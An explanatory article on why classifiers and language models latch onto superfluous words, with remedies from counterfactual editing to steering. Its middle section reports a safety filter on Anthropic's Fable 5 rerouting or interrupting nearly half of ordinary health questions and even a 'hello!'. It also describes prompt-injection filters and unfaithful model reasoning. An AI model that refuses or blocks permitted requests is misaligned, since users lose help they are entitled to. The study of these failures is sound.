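A model that reasons step by step before answering could notice that a word is irrelevant, but there is little evidence that it usually does. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested three models on pictures with misleading cues and found no significant improvement when they were asked to reason first. Warning them that such cues might be present and having them describe the cues before answering helped more. On one group of misleading pictures, the three models' accuracy was 48%, 38% and 49% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 58%, 53% and 57% with the warning. These results may not carry over to text, because a misleading word may be easier or harder to recognise than a misleading background.

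In the comparison with physicians, DeepSeek-R1, the model that wrote out its reasoning, was among the most sensitive to rewording. Its 32-billion-parameter version is a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek trained further on examples of reasoning, so Qwen2.5 is the natural comparison. DeepSeek-R1 was steadier than Qwen2.5 on self-care and visits but less steady on tests and referrals. The researchers also used different settings to generate DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the reasoning may not account for these differences.

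Other studies measure whether reasoning makes answers more accurate, not whether it makes them less sensitive to superfluous words. *CLEAR* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning improved results mainly on structured exam cases, and made most models worse on questions of medical knowledge and on real clinical cases. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, the models tended to send too many people to a doctor. Prompts modelled on human reasoning raised the share of self-care cases they recognised from 13.4% to between 24.6% and 29.8%, with little change for other cases.

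A model's written reasoning can also leave out a word that influenced its answer. If a prompt mentions that a famous professor favours option C, a model may choose C and then construct an argument for it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes this effect and reproduces part of it by training models on arithmetic. When a feature of the problem revealed the answer, the models relied more on skipping steps. Some models, such as OpenAI's policy-reading models, return their reasoning with each verdict, but developers can't assume that it will mention the decisive word. Editing the text and running the model again is still a better way to find that word.

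### Models that grade other models

Developers also use language models to grade the answers of other models. Such a grader is a classifier that follows instructions to label an answer acceptable or unacceptable, or to decide which of two answers is better. It may use length, formatting and expressions of doubt as shortcuts, because they often accompany quality without being part of it. A longer answer may contain more correct information, but it may also repeat itself. Bullet points change only how an answer looks. "I think" is harder to judge, since it can be a habit of speech or an honest sign that the answer may be wrong.

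*The MedPerturb Dataset* lists style preferences among the known risks of language-model graders and cites evidence that models prefer their own outputs, but measures neither effect. UNMASK found a link between refusal phrases and preferred answers in the data, not in any grader's behaviour. Even text with no real content can sometimes lead a grader to accept an answer. To measure the effect of length alone, one could restate a correct sentence within an answer and compare how often the grade changes with how often it changes when the original answer is graded twice.

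Graders also affect some of the results above. Yun and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash decide which conclusion each answer supported, so some of the 24% disagreement between answers to the same question may come from the grader's inconsistency. In *The Medium is the Message*, a small Llama model turned the answers into decisions. If an answer echoed the patient's colourful tone, the tone could have influenced the grader as well as the model that gave the advice. *Sense and Sensitivity* avoids this problem because its models answered the three questions with a plain yes or no.

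### What carries over to the models of late 2026

The triage studies tested models released between 2023 and 2025, and Tang and colleagues used even older ones. Their percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. The single-word triggers are the least likely to work on newer models, because the models they worked on had little information besides the examples.

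Sensitivity to tone seems more likely to persist. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, the Llama models were less robust to writing style than to any other pattern. GPT-4o matched the physicians on the original texts but scored 10 points lower when the language was colourful, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee stability. Wording still had some influence on GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, but those results concern the framing of a question, and the average effect was small. Neither they nor the triage results establish how a newer model will respond to an extra "really" in a patient's message.

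## What happens when such a classifier is put to use?

When a developer puts a text classifier in front of a chatbot, the classifier's label affects the answer the user gets. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, a large language model it released on 9 June 2026. Smaller AI systems checked each request, and those they flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went instead to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. At the launch, Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

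### Ordinary health questions

Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, measured how often the filter rerouted the public's health questions. They took the first 500 in alphabetical order from HealthSearchQA, a collection of 3,173 such questions, and typed each one once into a new conversation. They didn't have time to enter the whole collection because Fable 5 was available for only four days before Anthropic suspended it. They counted a question as rerouted if a notice of the switch appeared before any answer.

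The filter rerouted 243 of the 500 questions, or 48.6%. Fable 5 started to answer the other 257, but safety interruptions cut off 21 of those answers. Adiniaev and colleagues consider these interruptions the more worrying failure, because a reader may see an alarming statement without the qualification that would have followed it. They didn't record what Opus 4.8 did with the rerouted questions, so the study can't show how many users would have gone without an answer.

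The rates varied greatly by topic, type of question and wording:

| Grouped by | Questions | Rerouted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Oncology | 32 of 36 | 88.9% |
| Topic | Reproduction and pregnancy | 23 of 29 | 79.3% |
| Topic | Infectious disease | 34 of 50 | 68.0% |
| Topic | Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 | 26.3% |
| Type | Prognosis or severity | 101 of 160 | 63.1% |
| Type | Definition | 137 of 276 | 49.6% |
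| Type | Diagnosis | 1 of 34 | 2.9% |
| Type | Treatment | 0 of 21 | 0% |
| Word | "spread" | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Word | "survive" | 21 of 22 | 95% |
| Word | "cancer" | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| Word | "cured" | 47 of 54 | 87% |

Some of these groups are small, so the exact order of the topics is uncertain. For mental health, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 49%. The alphabetical selection also overrepresented questions about prognosis or severity, which made up 32% of the sample but only 13.4% of the full collection. Weighting the results to match the full collection gave an overall rate of 48.8% when done by question type and 47.5% when done by topic, so the selection doesn't explain the high overall rate.

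The result is consistent with Anthropic's figure of less than 5%, which covers sessions of every kind, including those about cooking or spreadsheets. If 5% of all sessions consisted of a single health question like these, and nothing else triggered the filter, a trigger rate of 48.6% on those questions would affect only about 2.4% of all sessions. Nearly half of the people with a health question would still lose access to the model they had chosen.

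### The word or the topic?

The high rates for "survive" and "cancer" suggest the filter reacted to particular words. The preprint, *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model* (2026), concluded that rerouting tracked disease vocabulary and the framing of the question "rather than unsafe intent". The published version, however, says the study can't identify which feature of a question caused the rerouting.

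The caution is justified because words and topics occur together in these questions. Questions containing "cancer" are usually about cancer, and those containing "survive" are usually about a serious illness. The type of question doesn't separate words from topics either, since people who ask how to manage a symptom often don't name a disease. The filter rerouted "Can a heart failure be cured?" but let Fable 5 answer "How can I stop heart palpitations?" The two questions differ in the condition they mention, their wording and what they ask.

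Cancer as a topic can't by itself explain why the filter rerouted questions containing "cured" at such a high rate. The filter rerouted 47 of these questions, but the sample had only 36 questions about oncology, so at least 11 of the 47 must have been about something else. A tendency to reroute any question about the course of a disease could still explain the high rate.

One pair of questions comes close to a counterfactual edit. The filter rerouted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but not the same question with "high" in place of "low". Neither word is superfluous, though, because swapping them changes the medical question. Adiniaev and colleagues also entered each question only once, and the system can give different results for the same text, so the difference may be due to chance.

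Paired edits could separate the word from the topic. These invented questions show how:

| | About cancer | Not about illness |
|---|---|---|
| With "survive" | Can you survive ovarian cancer? | Can you survive a week without a phone? |
| Without "survive" | Do people live through ovarian cancer? | Can people live for a week without a phone? |

If "survive" matters on its own, the filter should reroute the questions in the top row more often than those below them. If only the topic matters, it should reroute both questions about cancer equally often. It might also react to "survive" only when the question also mentions an illness. Researchers could test "cancer" the same way, by asking about a malignant tumour without using the word, or by asking whether Cancer and Leo are compatible star signs. They would need many such pairs and several runs of each question.

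Adiniaev and colleagues also gave the 500 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. It declined 10.3% of the questions that Anthropic's filter had rerouted and 27.2% of the others. If the rerouted questions had been obviously dangerous, one would expect Gemini to decline them more often than the others. This is only weak evidence that they were harmless, because the two companies use different safeguards and Gemini may have had other reasons to decline. No one independently judged whether the questions were harmless, and 73 of them involved emergencies, reproduction, children or mental health. Even so, at least one rerouted question, "How common is breast cancer in men?", seems harmless.

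### What Anthropic intended

Anthropic had expected many harmless requests to trigger its safeguards. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) at the launch that the company knew it would initially block some benign requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, which the company deliberately set to trigger on requests it knew were probably benign. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

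Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains why the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and harmful requests can look like ordinary research. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

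The filter was right about "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" if its class was supposed to mean "biology", because "cancer" is good evidence of that. If the class was supposed to mean "potentially harmful", the question is a false positive. Anthropic calls such cases false positives but chose to accept them.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might do so. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful request and F the cost of a false alarm. Blocking the request has the lower expected cost if:

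p × M > (1 − p) × F

A developer should block a request whenever the chance that it is harmful is greater than F / (F + M), where F is how bad a false alarm is and M is how bad a miss is. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should block every request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Even a classifier that used no shortcuts would then block many harmless requests, so a high rate of false alarms doesn't prove that the classifier relies on superfluous words.

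But a deliberately wide filter doesn't fully explain the pattern in the study. Fable 5 gave a complete answer to 47.2% of the questions, including "How can you tell if a breast lump is cancerous?" A policy of blocking biology gives little reason to answer that question but reroute the one about how common breast cancer is in men. Anthropic chose where to set the boundary, but a question's wording may have affected which side it fell on.

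For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and block, to include detailed exceptions for benign uses. It asked experts for feedback, created new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's own testing, this reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, now Claude Opus 5.

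Applying the 85% reduction to the study's 48.6% doesn't show that the filter now reroutes about 7% of health questions, because Anthropic measured the reduction across its own products, where the mix of biology requests may be very different. The 85% also covers all biology-related rerouting, not just false alarms. Anthropic says that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests but doesn't publish how many it misses. The study describes the filter of June 2026, and the company has since adjusted its safeguards again, when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

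### A greeting that triggered the filter

*It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), an article in the technology publication The Register, quotes a bug report from the launch by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. He wrote that the system switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session on his account in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In one of these sessions, he had typed only "hello!"

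The report has no confirmed explanation, but it gives little reason to suspect the word "hello". If the switch happened in nearly every session on his account, whatever he typed, the cause was probably something the sessions shared. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, an Italian article, reports that some observers guessed the filter also considered a user's profile and past conversations. It adds that Anthropic had not given full technical details.

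Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that covers later versions of the safeguards, says the checks review everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Text that the user didn't type can therefore trigger them. An epidemiologist's stored notes might well mention pathogens. But Famulare said no files or other project content had been loaded, and the help page doesn't establish what happened on his account in June. Sending "hello!" from other accounts, and a different greeting from his, would have been a simple test of whether the word mattered.

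Anthropic told The Register that it had made its safeguards too strict and was working to reduce false positives for biological research. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Silicon Canals reported. After Fable 5 returned in July, users posted screenshots of the safeguards flagging questions about mitochondria and about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly*. These questions fit the policy that Anthropic later described because they are about biology, but "Hello!" does not fit it.

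### Identity terms and the word "ignore"

Toxicity filters had the same problem years earlier. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues studied a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, because people often used it as an insult. So the classifier could give a high toxicity score to a harmless sentence in which someone said they were gay.

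Dixon and colleagues tested this by putting different identity terms into the same sentence templates. The study of health questions lacks this kind of comparison. The problem persists, at least in models of BERT's generation. In Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 tests, BERT relied on words for religious, ethnic or sexual groups when it judged toxicity.

Filters against prompt injection have a similar problem. A prompt injection is text meant to replace a language model's instructions, such as a hidden instruction on a web page to ignore what the user asked for. Attacks therefore often contain the word "ignore", and a filter could easily learn to use it as a shortcut, but the word also appears in harmless questions such as "Can I ignore a small crack in my windscreen?"

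In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set of 339 harmless texts containing words typical of prompt injection attacks. The accuracy of leading filters fell to about 60%, meaning they wrongly flagged about 40% of the texts. It is unclear how many of these false alarms the words themselves caused, as with the probes that flagged harmless questions containing "kill".

Filters may be especially prone to this mistake because harmful intent is hard to learn from labels. In the contests between 37 features, harmful advice was among the weakest. If most of the harmful examples in a filter's training data are about pathogens and most of the harmless ones are not, the filter may learn the topic more easily than the intent.

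### Why most alarms can be false

A filter can make few mistakes on harmless requests and still be wrong about nearly every request it flags. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million requests would then give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
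| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer directly:

P(harmful | flagged) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

Catching the one remaining harmful request would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, but that share would still be only about 9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,100 harmless requests.

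The filter can still be useful with these invented numbers. A flagged request has about a 1% chance of being harmful, which is about 100 times the average and ten times the threshold in the earlier cost example. It may be reasonable to send such a request to a weaker model, which can still answer most questions, but closing the user's account would be much less reasonable because about 99 in 100 flagged requests are harmless.

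Adding a second filter catches more harmful requests but can also add false alarms. The two systems in the health study mostly stopped different questions. Anthropic's filter rerouted 243, and Gemini declined 70 that the filter had let through. A service that blocked every question stopped by either system would have blocked 313 of the 500, or 62.6%.

### Errors that affect the same people

The table above doesn't show whose requests make up the 9,999 false alarms. If they were spread evenly, someone who sent 10 harmless requests would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. But a filter that relies on a word makes its mistakes wherever that word appears. Suppose that 2% of harmless requests mention cancer and that the filter flags 45% of those, but only 0.1% of the others. The average is still about 1%:

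0.02 × 45% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 1.0%

Someone who sends 10 questions about cancer can now expect four or five false alarms, while someone who asks about other things can expect one in every 1,000 questions. A developer who looks only at the average error rate can't tell this filter from one whose errors are spread evenly across topics.

Independent tests of Fable 5 also found large differences between groups of requests. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows that the safeguards rerouted every task in the ProgramBench benchmark. Another edition of the article reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. A customer whose work resembles ProgramBench would learn almost nothing from the overall average about how the model would perform for them.

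Repeated false alarms are also a problem for people whose work involves the flagged words. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, complained in June that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. In July, after the model's return, he posted a screenshot of it apparently refusing to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. These reports come from one person, but they are what one would expect if the errors depend on what someone works on rather than on chance.

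A single false alarm can also affect the rest of a conversation. After a switch, later messages also go to the weaker model unless the user switches back. If the user does, the original request may trigger the filter again, according to Anthropic's help page, because it is still part of the conversation. The page recommends editing the message, which often helps. This is easier when a superfluous word caused the alarm than when the topic did, because a person who wants to know about cancer has to ask about it.

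Mistakes can also appear suddenly in work that had caused no trouble. Loukides describes a tool he had used daily for a couple of months to check his reading for anything important he had missed. It stopped working when the safeguards of another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, flagged it as possible cybersecurity work. It ran without problems on the company's Haiku model. Adiniaev and colleagues propose that auditors measure rerouting and interrupted answers whenever a company releases or updates a model, because an update could double their rate on ordinary health questions without anyone noticing.

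Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer may miss errors, because the word that causes a mistake can also make the classifier confident. Consider a linear filter with a bias of −4 and invented weights of +3 each for "survive" and "cancer". "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" has a sum of +2, which gives an 88% probability of being harmful. Without "survive", the sum is −1 and the probability falls to 27%. A dangerous request with a sum of +2 would also get 88%, so a developer can't tell from the probability which of the two is the mistake.

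If the developer sends only cases between 40% and 60% for review, nobody will check the question about ovarian cancer. Alkaeed and colleagues' tests showed that the confidence of large language models isn't a dependable warning either. Reviewing every alarm would catch these mistakes, but in the base-rate example that would mean reading 10,098 requests to find 99 harmful ones.

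## What makes a model give such words less weight?

Reviewing alarms catches a classifier's mistakes only after it has made them. Developers can also try to stop the model from relying on the word. With a linear model, they can delete suspect words from its vocabulary. Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier to sort words into genuine and spurious, so nobody had to judge each one by hand. Removing the spurious words helped on some sentences but did about as much harm on others. Deletion also doesn't suit a word like "not", which a model needs in some texts. Most other remedies leave the word in the text and change what the model learns about it.

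### Rewriting the training texts

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

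The formula for training a linear model shows why this helps. Suppose the training set contains "The performances were excellent" and an edited copy, "The performances were lackluster". With a learning rate of 0.1 and all weights starting at zero, the positive sentence adds 0.05 to the weight of each of its words and the negative one subtracts 0.05. After the first round, "excellent" has a weight of 0.05, "lackluster" has −0.05, and "performances" is still at zero. The two errors remain equal and opposite in later rounds, so "performances" never gains weight.

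Something similar happened with the real reviews. Linear models trained on only the original or only the edited reviews gave large weights to words such as "romantic" and "horror". The editors had no reason to change these words, so the words stopped predicting the label once the training set contained both versions. Models trained on both versions also did better on reviews from elsewhere. BERT was 89.4% accurate on Yelp reviews after training on 3,400 original and edited film reviews, compared with 85.3% after training on 3,400 original ones.

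The same cancelling can remove weight from words that matter. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) give the example of a photo caption about a lady and her two children eating a pizza. An editor makes the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". From this pair, a simple model learns to give weight only to the verb and none to "two", although changing "two" to "three" would also have made the sentence false.

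To test this, Joshi and He fine-tuned RoBERTa for natural language inference on 1,400 sentence pairs, half of them edited by inserting words. The model was 79.3% accurate on other pairs edited this way, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on unedited pairs. But on pairs whose edits changed a negation, it was only 55.0% accurate, while the model trained on unedited pairs was 69.3% accurate.

Editing can also strengthen a shortcut. Adding the edited examples raised the share of contradictions among sentences with a negation word. Editors seem to have used negation to create contradictions, as the workers who wrote the original sentences did. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training with edited examples and 63.3% without them.

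In Joshi and He's tests, edited inference examples helped on a different dataset only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also found them no more useful than a similar number of ordinary examples. If editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, there is little reason to pay for edits as training data. Editing may have helped more with film reviews because a review contains many opinion words and an editor has to change several, while one change is often enough for a short sentence.

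A language model can write more varied edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used one to make larger changes to reviews than human editors were supposed to make. These edits improved sentiment classifiers and in some settings worked better than human edits. More variety should reduce the problem that Joshi and He describe, but larger edits are also more likely to replace words like "performances", and when they do, the corrections to those words no longer cancel.

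### Giving the exceptions more influence

Developers can also change how much each text counts in training, without editing the texts. They divide the training set into groups by label and suspected shortcut, such as negative reviews that mention performances. In the earlier example, 95 of every 100 reviews that mentioned performances were positive and 5 were negative. If each of those negative reviews counts 19 times, the two groups have equal influence. The word then no longer predicts either class, and its weight settles at zero if no other word has any influence.

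Some methods adjust the influence of the groups during training. They try to minimise the loss of whichever group the model currently handles worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. Either way, someone must know which feature to use for the groups, and the training set must contain some exceptions.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that retraining only a network's final layer may be enough to make it give irrelevant features less weight. They trained an image classifier to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which 95% of the birds had the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. The network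 had learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer gave the background too much weight.

They therefore retrained only the final layer, using a small set of examples in which every group was equally common. This amounts to fitting a logistic regression to the network's activations, which is quick even for a large network. Ravuru and Srivastava used the same approach for their toxicity classifiers.

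Retraining the final layer can't recover a feature that the rest of the network never learned. In another experiment, each picture combined an easily recognised handwritten digit with a harder image that also indicated the class. If even a few training pictures had the wrong digit for their class, the activations contained good information about the harder image. They contained much less when the digit always matched the class and the harder image was a photograph of a car or truck.

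### Training beside a model that knows only the shortcut

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used a second model to absorb the shortcut. They first trained a simple model that could see only the suspect feature. Then they trained the main model while combining the two models' predictions:

p̂_c = p_c · b_c / Σₖ p_k · b_k

Here p_c and b_c are the probabilities that the main model and the shortcut-only model assign to class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Training measures the error of the combined prediction p̂ but changes only the main model. After training, the main model makes predictions without the shortcut-only model.

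Suppose the shortcut-only model gives a review containing "performances" a 95% probability of being positive, while the main model starts at 50%. The combined probability is 95%. In the earlier example, the corrections from positive and negative reviews also cancelled at 95%, but only after the word's weight had reached 2.94. Here the shortcut-only model already accounts for the correlation, so the main model's weight for the word can stay at zero.

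To test the combined method, Clark and colleagues added a token to the second sentence of each MNLI pair. The token indicated the correct class 80% of the time in training but was random in the test. Accuracy was 69.4% with ordinary training and 76.3% with the combined method. A model trained with random tokens reached 78.9%, so the combined method recovered most of the lost accuracy.

A simpler method also uses the shortcut-only model but gives each training example a weight of 1 − b, where b is that model's probability for the correct class. It did almost as well in this test, at 75.4%. It did much worse when the token nearly always indicated a wrong class, with an accuracy of 70.4% against 77.3% for the combined method. The shortcut-only model could then rule out one of the three classes but not choose between the other two. It therefore gave the correct class a probability of about 50%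 in almost every example, so nearly all the examples had the same weight.

The combined method can overcorrect, because it assumes that the shortcut and the rest of the text are independent once the label is known. In one test, one token indicated a class and a second token showed when the first was unreliable. In those cases, the main model learned to count the first token as evidence against the class it indicated, giving that class an average probability of 22.5% when an unbiased model would give 33%. Clark and colleagues fixed this by letting the main model learn how much weight to give the shortcut-only model for each text. On some other tasks, the main model then learned to give it no weight. To prevent that, they needed a setting that they chose using the test data, so the results for that version may be too favourable.

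Even when the method works as intended, the main model learns little from texts that the shortcut already explains, a drawback similar to gradient starvation. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively reduces the amount of training data.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

Pretraining gives a language model a representation of each word before it sees any labels for the task. Chew and colleagues examined how fine-tuning affects these representations. They gave RoBERTa one word at a time and looked for that word's nearest neighbours, the words with the most similar representations. Their opening example is "performances", but they measured other words. For one experiment, they selected Amazon reviews so that every review with "movie" was negative and every review with "book" was positive.

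Before fine-tuning, the words whose representations were closest to that of "movie" included "film" and "music", but afterwards they included "disappointing", "flawed" and "wasted". Fine-tuning on ordinary film reviews also changed the neighbours of "Spielberg" from names such as "Goldberg" to words such as "exquisite" and "remarkable". Once a neutral word has nearly the same representation as a word of praise or complaint, the final layer cannot easily separate them.

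To measure the change, Chew and colleagues took a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning and asked a reference model how positive each one was:

score = (1/K) Σᵢ |f(nᵢ) − f(nᵢ′)|

Here K is 100, nᵢ and nᵢ′ are the neighbours before and after, and f is the reference model's probability of "positive". "Movie" scored 67.4 percentage points after training on the selected reviews but only 0.09 after training on unselected ones. "Film", a near-synonym that had not been tied to either class, scored 0.03.

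Their remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its pretrained state. One version adds this term to the loss:

λ Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ⁰ is its value before fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another version penalises changes in the words' representations. Developers can also freeze the language model and train only the final layer or an added prompt made of trainable numbers.

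The table shows accuracy in percent for the Amazon reviews and for online comments in which "people" always accompanied the label "toxic". "Same pattern" means test texts selected the same way as the training texts. "Pattern broken" means unselected texts that contain at least one of the chosen words.

| Method | Reviews, same pattern | Reviews, pattern broken | Comments, same pattern | Comments, pattern broken |
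|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| Frozen model, final layer only | 89.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| Frozen model, trainable prompt | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Penalty on changed representations | 92.9 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| Penalty on changed parameters | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Final layer retrained, few unselected texts | 93.6 | 83.1 | 86.3 | 75.0 |
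| Final layer retrained, many unselected texts | 93.4 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 78.0 |
| Trained on unselected texts from the start | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

Chew and colleagues take these results as evidence against Kirichenko and colleagues' view that ordinary training learns good enough features. The table partly supports both views. Retraining the final layer with many unselected texts closed most of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the model in the last row (84% on reviews and 87% on comments). So most of the damage could be repaired in the final layer, even though the chosen words matched the labels perfectly in training. But the penalty on changed parameters did slightly better without training on any unselected texts.

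The penalty protects only against links that the model learns in fine-tuning. If the model already linked "Spielberg" to praise in pretraining, keeping the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one preserves that link.

### Asking people which features matter

The words that people highlight as their reasons can also guide training. Kaushik and colleagues describe a 2007 method in which researchers removed the highlighted words from each text and trained a classifier to distinguish the originals from the stripped copies. Both versions contain the superfluous words, so those words can't help the classifier tell them apart. Kaushik and colleagues note that highlights are easier to collect than edits, but that it is less clear how to use them with a neural network, whose features are not neatly separated by word.

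Highlights improved the predictions in the study of crime reports, but Kamp and colleagues' results were less encouraging.

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people switch off a trained neural network's hidden features, the patterns it has learned to detect, if they seem irrelevant to the task. This improved convolutional networks, which scan a text for short patterns, when the training data were biased or differed from the test data. But someone has to recognise what a hidden feature responds to, and it may respond to useful words as well as superfluous ones. People may also switch off good evidence. For example, "upon" can help identify an author, but many people would see no reason why it should.

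### Correcting a model while it answers

Retraining a large language model that classifies from instructions is often impractical. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, instead correct individual answers as the model produces them. They asked an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 whether hospital discharge summaries showed that a patient had each of 16 diseases. For every summary, they described the patient to the model once as male and once as female, without changing the medical record. Depending on the disease, the answer differed in 9.7% (gout) to 53.5% (high blood pressure) of cases.

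Their method estimates how strongly each layer of the model favours "Yes" over "No". This margin is positive for "Yes" and negative for "No". The method compares the margin at an early layer, where the model first seems to settle on an answer, with the margin at the last layer:

- If both layers favour the same answer and the preference has grown by more than a set amount, the method pushes the model further towards that answer.
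- If both favour "Yes" but the preference has not grown enough, it pushes towards "No".
- In all other cases, it leaves the answer alone.

The new margin is m + 2αe, where m is the original margin, α is the strength of the correction, and e is the early margin, with its sign reversed when the method pushes towards "No". Suppose the early margin is 1.5, the last margin (m) is 1.2, and α is 0.5, as in the main test. The preference for "Yes" has shrunk, so the method subtracts 1.5. The new margin is −0.3, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No".

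The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and turned 1.3% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Because correct answers were far more common, the net gain was only 201 correct answers out of roughly 17,200, or about 1.2 percentage points. The share of cases in which gender changed the answer fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall and from 53.5% to 38.0% for high blood pressure, but it rose by more than 3 percentage points for two other diseases.

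Sakib and colleagues didn't specify which feature the method should target, yet it corrected 19.8% of the errors that depended on gender and only 4.9% of those that didn't. Some of the gain may still have come from strengthening whichever answer, "Yes" or "No", the model already rated more likely. That can't turn "Yes" into "No", but the prompt also allowed "Questionable", which the method may sometimes have changed to the correct definite answer.

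Changing the prompt did more harm than good. Telling the model to rely strictly on clinical findings made 126 more answers wrong than it corrected, and asking it to reason step by step made almost half of its correct answers wrong. None of these prompts told the model to ignore gender, so the results don't show whether naming the feature would have worked, as it often did for fine-tuned models in the tests that set 37 features against each other. Sakib and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and only on medical texts. The strength of the correction also needs tuning, because the weaker settings made more answers wrong than they corrected in the task of classifying drug use from patients' notes.

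### What the remedies require and what they cost

Deleting a word, balancing groups and training a shortcut-only model all require developers to suspect a particular feature, though a tool such as UNMASK can suggest candidates. Human editing, the penalty on changed parameters and the steering method don't require a list of suspect words. To check that the penalty or steering worked, however, developers still need texts in which the word is misleading. Chew and colleagues appear to have consulted such texts when they set the strength of their penalty. Developers who didn't know which words to suspect would have to set the strength without such texts.

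Most of the remedies slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary texts. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after each remedy, with the same number of training examples. For models trained on edited reviews, the harder texts are other edited reviews. For the two methods that use a shortcut-only model, the harder texts are the HANS sentence pairs, which are designed to reveal when a model relies on words the two sentences share.

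| Remedy | Model | Ordinary texts | Harder texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited reviews | Linear model | 85.1 → 83.7 | 54.3 → 87.3 |
| Edited reviews | BERT | 90.2 → 88.5 | 86.1 → 95.1 |
| Examples weighted by 1 − b | BERT | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 |
| Combined predictions | BERT | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |

The gains on edited reviews overstate how much the models improved, because the models had trained on reviews edited in the same way. BERT could tell edited reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, so the edited reviews have a recognisable style.

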